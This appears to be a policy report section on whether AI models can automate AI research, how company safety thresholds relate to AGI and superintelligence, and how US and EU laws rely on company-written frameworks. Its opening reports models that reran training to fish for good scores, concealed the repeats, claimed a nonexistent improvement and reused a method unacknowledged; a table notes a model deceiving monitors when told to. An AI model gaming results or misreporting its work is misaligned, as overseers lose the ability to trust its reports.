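*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that does not depend on a reviewer's taste. Epoch AI took a recent training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and chose models that had never seen the paper about it. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent its own method. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain over the starting point. On a generous reading it achieved 35 per cent, but its method made training much slower, and it seems to have copied the useful parts from earlier work. Claude Fable 5's method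 did not improve performance, although the model reported an improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were by repeating almost identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Fable 5 wrote in its working that this was "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol did not mention the repeats in its write-up. This matters for the company thresholds as well as the test, because people cannot hand research over to a model if they have to check every result.

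GPT-6 Astra did better than either, but its training data probably included the human method, and it rebuilt part of that method without acknowledging it. Its score is therefore weak evidence of whether it could have invented the method. It still didn't match the original, which suggests that these models also struggle to carry out a good idea.

Evidence from inside the companies is more impressive. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Its agents do 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human work, although they still rarely do high-level planning. The Decoder reports that Sol carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. Prime Intellect found that Fable 5 and Claude Opus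 5 did far better than other models in a contest to train a small language model faster, though no agent produced a fundamentally new method.

These results are compatible with METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled, because AI can speed up research a great deal without doing all of it. Suppose AI makes a share *s* of the work instantaneous and people do the rest as before. The work then goes faster by a factor of

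$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

AI would have to remove half the work to double the speed, and 80 per cent to increase it fivefold. In practice the gain would be smaller, because researchers also wait for computing power, as Help Net Security notes.

On this simple model, a company could reach Anthropic's doubling with agents that do the engineering while people choose the research questions. Such agents would not be AGI under any definition that requires the full range of human abilities. Reaching OpenAI's fivefold pace would probably require agents to take over much of the judgement that the agents in both studies lacked. OpenAI's Critical level is therefore closer to AGI than Anthropic's acceleration test, although Anthropic's other test, replacing its whole research staff, may be closer still.

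The studies tested models from the summer, and newer models are more capable. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, above the pre-Astra trend. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated researcher by March 2028.

### Why no level defines superintelligence

Companies set safety levels so that they can take precautions in time. They therefore look for the lowest level of ability at which a model could cause severe harm, as Google DeepMind does explicitly. Superintelligence is far above that point. A system that greatly exceeded people at almost everything would already have passed every other threshold, so a separate level for it would come too late to be useful.

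A level also needs precautions, and nobody knows which would be enough for a superintelligence. The companies already struggle to set precautions for lower levels. Anthropic no longer defines ASL-4, and OpenAI released a model at its Critical level without publishing a safeguards standard for that level.

The thresholds for automated research come closest to AGI and superintelligence. OpenAI's "superhuman research-scientist agent" would be superhuman in one profession, far short of the "virtually all domains" in Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. When Google DeepMind explains why full automation calls for exceptional security, it mentions "potentially superhuman AI systems" as a possible result of reaching the level, not as part of the test for it. Anthropic intends its threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, because that could bring on all the other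 threats very quickly. All three companies are watching for the process that I. J. Good thought would lead to superintelligence.

Superintelligence might also arise in other ways, for example from a very large number of ordinary agents working together. A test of a single model could miss this. Google DeepMind's acceleration level is better suited to detecting it because the company measures the effect on AI progress, which it expects to come from systems of models built into how researchers work. But a collective that was very good at persuasion or finance would not reach that level if nobody used it for AI research.

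Google DeepMind's tracked level for stealth is the closest match to the Sanders-Casar bill's test of whether a system could disempower humanity, since both concern human control. But DeepMind's level has a far lower threshold. A model reaches it when the company "cannot rule out" that the model could significantly undermine human control if no safeguards were added, while the bill covers systems that can plan and carry out a takeover that disempowers all of humanity.

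### GPT-6 Astra under each test

To show the differences most clearly, the table applies all the tests to one model, the original GPT-6 Astra of September 2026. It treats the Sanders-Casar bill as if Congress had passed it.

| Test | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter's AGI | Undetermined | Nobody has measured Astra against most paid work, or settled whether physical work counts |
| Levels of AGI, "Emerging" | Yes | The chatbots of about 2024 already qualified |
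| Levels of AGI, "Competent" | Undetermined | The scheme has no agreed set of tasks on which to find a percentile |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 100 per cent | Undetermined | No published score; if saved notes don't count as memory, it cannot exceed 90 |
| OpenAI High, biology | Yes | OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Yes | It found and used unknown flaws in well-protected software without guidance |
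| OpenAI High, self-improvement | No | It solved 78 per cent of the debugging tasks, short of the preset score |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Yes | Its training compute almost certainly exceeded 10^25 |
| California SB 53, frontier model | Yes, very probably | Its training compute would exceed 10^26 after about a month |
| Executive Order 14409 | Undetermined | The test is classified |
| Sanders-Casar, exceeds people in most domains | Undetermined | The sponsors' description does not specify which people, or by how much |
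| Sanders-Casar, able to disempower humanity | No, on present evidence | Outside testers saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, though no test covers the whole ability |
| Sanders-Casar, precursor characteristics | Yes | One is enough, and Astra can deceive monitors when told to |
| Sanders-Casar, pause on large models | Yes | The threshold is 10^25 |

The verdicts on compute are estimates. Axios reports that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for Astra, in its largest training run so far, but does not give the number of operations. If each chip completed 400 trillion useful operations a second, as in the earlier example of a large cluster, the total would be

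$$10^{5} \times (4 \times 10^{14}) = 4 \times 10^{19}$$

operations a second. The run would pass the European threshold in about three days and the American one in 29. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, is 6.4 × 10^25, so a larger run than that would exceed the European figure in any case.

Four of the five undetermined verdicts come from comparisons with people. More testing could settle some of them, but only after someone decides which people and tasks to use. OpenAI quotes an early customer who compares Astra's legal work to that of a discerning lawyer. That comparison is useful to a law firm choosing software, but even similar quotations from every profession would not show that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

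The remaining verdict is undetermined because the information needed to reach it is secret. Brockman told reporters that the US government had reviewed Astra and had nothing to change, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). But the review is voluntary and is not official clearance, so we can't tell from it whether Astra counted as a covered model.

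A "yes" in one row also does not predict a "yes" in another. Astra is Critical for cybersecurity but below High for self-improvement, although both ratings come from the same company document. GPT-6.2 Astra reached High for self-improvement in November, which changed that row but did not settle any of the disputes about AGI.

### Is the comparison a category mistake?

A critic could object that no safety level corresponds to AGI because the two are different kinds of things. AGI describes how capable a system is in general, and perhaps what kind of mind it has, whereas a safety level is a management tool that companies use to decide when a system needs stricter safeguards.

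The critic can cite evidence about both AGI and the companies' levels. Siegler reports that Brockman himself called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of human intelligence. The companies chose their thresholds to prevent particular harms and revise them when their view of the danger changes. Anthropic's ASLs no longer describe models, so we can't infer how intelligent Claude Opus 4 was from its ASL-3 protections.

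The objection is right about ASLs and about any claim that a level and AGI are the same thing, but evidence can still link two different categories. Fire codes do not define skyscrapers, yet someone who knows that a building has eighty floors can predict much about which fire rules apply. Similarly, if a system could do nearly all non-physical work at an expert level, its developer should expect it to reach the thresholds for automated research and should prepare the safeguards beforehand.

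The reverse prediction, from a "Critical" rating to AGI, is much weaker. OpenAI gave its model that rating on 1 September because the model could break into a browser, and did not declare that it had reached AGI.

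## Can the law rely on thresholds that companies write for themselves?

Lawmakers who want to regulate what models can do, and not only how much compute went into them, need someone to decide which abilities are dangerous. California, New York and the European Union have mostly left that decision to the companies. Large developers must adopt and follow a safety framework, but they choose its thresholds themselves.

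### From a promise to a duty

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish frameworks with thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Nobody had the power to penalise a company for breaking these promises.

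California made part of this compulsory with SB 53. In the bill's findings, which AGORA reproduces, the legislature noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that some developers reported too little. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying the requirements would formalise what Anthropic and many other companies already did. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the approach "very light-touch".

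Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards and its internal use of models. No official approves the framework. The attorney general can sue over a framework that isn't "compliant", and might win if a threshold is absurdly high, because the thresholds must identify catastrophic risks as the law defines them. A merely lenient threshold would be much harder to challenge, since the law sets no standard for a good one.

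A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, but nobody has to approve the justification. If the company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Even for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold for counting as large, the maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

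New York's RAISE Act is very similar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' framework requirements as identical, although New York's wording is slightly stricter. New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California asks only how it "approaches" them. Under the amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation. The text also creates an office that can write rules and require companies to send in their frameworks. The office has no express power to reject a threshold. It could try to claim that power through its general rulemaking authority, but a developer would probably challenge the rule in court.

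The European version requires more. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter must divide each risk into tiers, state which risks it would accept, and justify both choices. It must also describe the safeguards each tier would require and estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier it has reached.

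CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies still choose how much risk to accept, but have to choose in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance just before a release. That is better than a promise to be careful, but the protection is limited because a signatory can update its framework at any time if it records how and why in a changelog and keeps the framework "state-of-the-art". It has to send the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update, so officials would at least see a change that looked self-serving.

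The Commission does not approve frameworks in advance either, but under the AI Act it can demand stronger safeguards, restrict a model, or fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. The fines are for breaching the Act, not the Code, but a signatory that ignored its own framework would struggle to show that it had managed its risks properly.

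| Instrument | Who sets the thresholds | Can an official reject them? | If the company changes them | If the company breaks its framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | The company | No | No legal consequence | No legal consequence |
| California SB 53 | The company | No approval step | New text and reasons within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The company | No express power | New text and reasons within 30 days | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
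| EU Code of Practice | The company, with a justification | Not in advance, but the Commission can demand stronger safeguards | Changelog, and a copy to the AI Office within five business days | Possible fine under the AI Act |

These penalties matter only if somebody discovers the breach. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. The law also requires companies to keep, for five years, whatever they redact from published documents, which would help an investigation once one had begun.

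### Which document does the law enforce?

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two frameworks. One is the policy they are known for, and the other exists to satisfy the law.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves statutory definitions of catastrophic risk to separate documents. One of these is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote for SB 53. It covers cyber offence and radiological and nuclear threats, which have no thresholds in the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the law has widened the company's commitments in this respect.

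But a separate legal document also leaves the better-known policy easier to change. On 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. If the Responsible Scaling Policy had been its framework under SB 53, the law would have required Anthropic to publish the change and its reasons, which it did anyway. Because the compliance document is separate, SB 53 may not have applied to the change.

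OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework shows the difference more clearly. OpenAI says the document is its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The document defines its third tier for cyber offence in almost the same words that the Preparedness Framework uses to define Critical, but omits the duty to halt development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Instead, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed "acceptable" levels, but doesn't quantify "acceptable".

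SB 53 might therefore not cover whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule when it kept working on GPT-6 Astra. The attorney general could argue in reply that the two documents form one framework, since OpenAI says they describe its practices "together". SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban could cover claims about the Preparedness Framework.

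The legal document is also closer to the debate about superintelligence. At OpenAI's third tier for loss of control, a model is "superior to the most expert humans in executing most complex projects", can work alone for long periods, and can evade human control without reliable detection. OpenAI doesn't call this superintelligence and describes most of these tiers as exploratory, but California can enforce the document that contains this general comparison with human experts. The published version doesn't say which safeguards a model at that tier would need, so it is hard to see what the state would enforce.

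A company's thresholds can also differ from the statute's. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes death or serious injury to more than 50 people, while OpenAI's framework gives the example of more than 50 fatalities and doesn't mention injuries. An accident that killed 20 people and seriously injured 200 would meet the state's definition but not fit OpenAI's example. OpenAI also says it intends the framework to cover all catastrophic risks under the law, so this is probably loose drafting, but a regulator with the power to review the framework could have asked for a correction.

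### When a rival is less careful

The Preparedness Framework allows OpenAI to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must rigorously confirm the release and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger. The clause is narrower than Fortune's report, which described it as a willingness to release a "critical risk" model once a rival had released a similar one.

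The argument for such a clause is sensible. Once criminals can get a dangerous ability from one company's model, strict limits on another company's model prevent less harm but still inconvenience biologists and security researchers. However, the conditions offer limited protection. If the rival has almost no safeguards, a company could have stronger ones that are still very weak. Several companies could also each add a risk too small to seem meaningful, but together raise the total risk a great deal.

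OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" as one of the factors when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce how much this factor influenced the decision.

Anthropic's policy mostly works in the opposite direction. Williams and Freund explain that the company now starts from weaker safeguards than before and promises more if competitors are also careful or if it has a clear lead. It has also promised a "significant effort" to match any competitor's safeguard that is much better and no more expensive, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Williams and Freund welcome this last promise, but worry that other companies will treat Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like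 its Risk Reports.

Conditional promises are hard to enforce. Suppose Anthropic's pledge to delay a model when it has a clear lead were part of its framework under SB 53. To enforce it, the attorney general would have to prove that Anthropic had clear evidence that no competitor would soon build a similar model, and Anthropic expects that it often won't have enough information to tell whether one would. A legislature could avoid this problem by barring such conditions from the legally required framework, or by making a company notify the regulator before it relies on one.

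### Why borrow at all?

The best reason for using companies' thresholds is that companies can revise them as researchers learn more. Between April and July 2026, Anthropic revised the wording of its thresholds three times, twice for automated research and once for novel weapons. A legislature could not have kept up, and would have been enforcing definitions that Anthropic no longer thought correct. Companies also know their models best and can test them before anyone else has access. A law that builds on existing frameworks can take effect quickly, as California's did within about three months of the governor signing it.

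The same freedom is the main reason to distrust thresholds that companies write for themselves. A law that punishes a company for breaking its framework, but doesn't judge what the framework contains, gives the company a reason to promise little. OpenAI's Governance Framework says the company "may" seek input from external experts, and that this "may" include independent evaluators. Those statements arguably meet SB 53's requirement to describe how the company uses third parties, but they would be almost impossible to break. A competitor that promised an outside review of every model would face a penalty for missing one.

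Borrowed thresholds are also difficult to compare. METR (2025) has published a sample framework with example wording and blanks for a company to fill in. It draws mainly on the EU Code and partly on *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of the companies' published policies. A shared template makes omissions easier to spot, but two companies can fill it in with very different ideas of a severe risk, so their levels won't necessarily be equivalent.

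### Minimum standards and licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, the federal bill that would replace the state laws on this subject, would keep the companies' frameworks but add outside checks. Under the U.S. House text, a Commerce Department official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks. Developers would still identify their own thresholds. The bill doesn't make clear whether the official could reject a threshold as too high or only require every framework to include one.

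Every large developer would also need an annual audit by a third party with no financial stake in the company. The auditor would check whether the developer had followed its framework. This would fix the problem ARI identified in California, but a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

The bill therefore requires the very largest developers to hire an "independent verification organisation", which would judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. A verifier would need a federal licence, and would have to explain its tests and show that it is independent of the AI industry. It would lose the licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the failure and recommended a remedy that the developer ignored. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer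 the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one.

This is the most serious of the American proposals for checking the thresholds themselves. One weakness is that the developer would hire its own verifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could take their business to a more lenient one. The threat of losing a licence discourages such leniency, and the bill would have Congress's auditors report each year on whether the verifiers were independent.

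Another weakness is the standard. Safeguards are acceptable under the bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills a million people, and that its medical discoveries will save 500 lives. The expected number of deaths is

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 100$$

so the model passes on this simple count of lives. If the chance is really one in 1,000, the expected number is 1,000 and the model fails. No available test can reliably tell those two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened. The standard also lets a more useful model be more dangerous. A fixed limit on the chance of disaster would avoid that, although verifiers would still have to estimate the chance, and some very beneficial models would never reach the public.

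### Who could say no?

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* contrasts two company proposals from June 2026. Under OpenAI's plan, an evaluator could not block a model's deployment. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system like aircraft certification, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed testing. Anthropic also argued that Congress should override state laws only if it enacted a federal regime at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposed.

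Another design would require the government to persuade a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking the model. That would protect companies from overcautious or politically motivated officials. But the government might have only days to prove its case about a model that the developer understands far better.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model before holding a hearing. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, the developer could then request an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could also challenge the order in federal court. Under Anthropic's June proposal, a failed test could be enough to block a model.

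Governments could also do the testing. A public institute doesn't depend on the developer's fees, and it can use secret information that a private auditor can't see, which matters most for nuclear weapons. The executive order of June 2026 already offers developers classified testing for hacking ability, but they can decline it. Someone still has to decide which test results make a model too dangerous to release, and if only one country sets such a limit, its companies will complain that their foreign rivals face none.

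An international agreement could address that complaint by setting a common limit, but the Seoul commitments left each company to choose its own thresholds.
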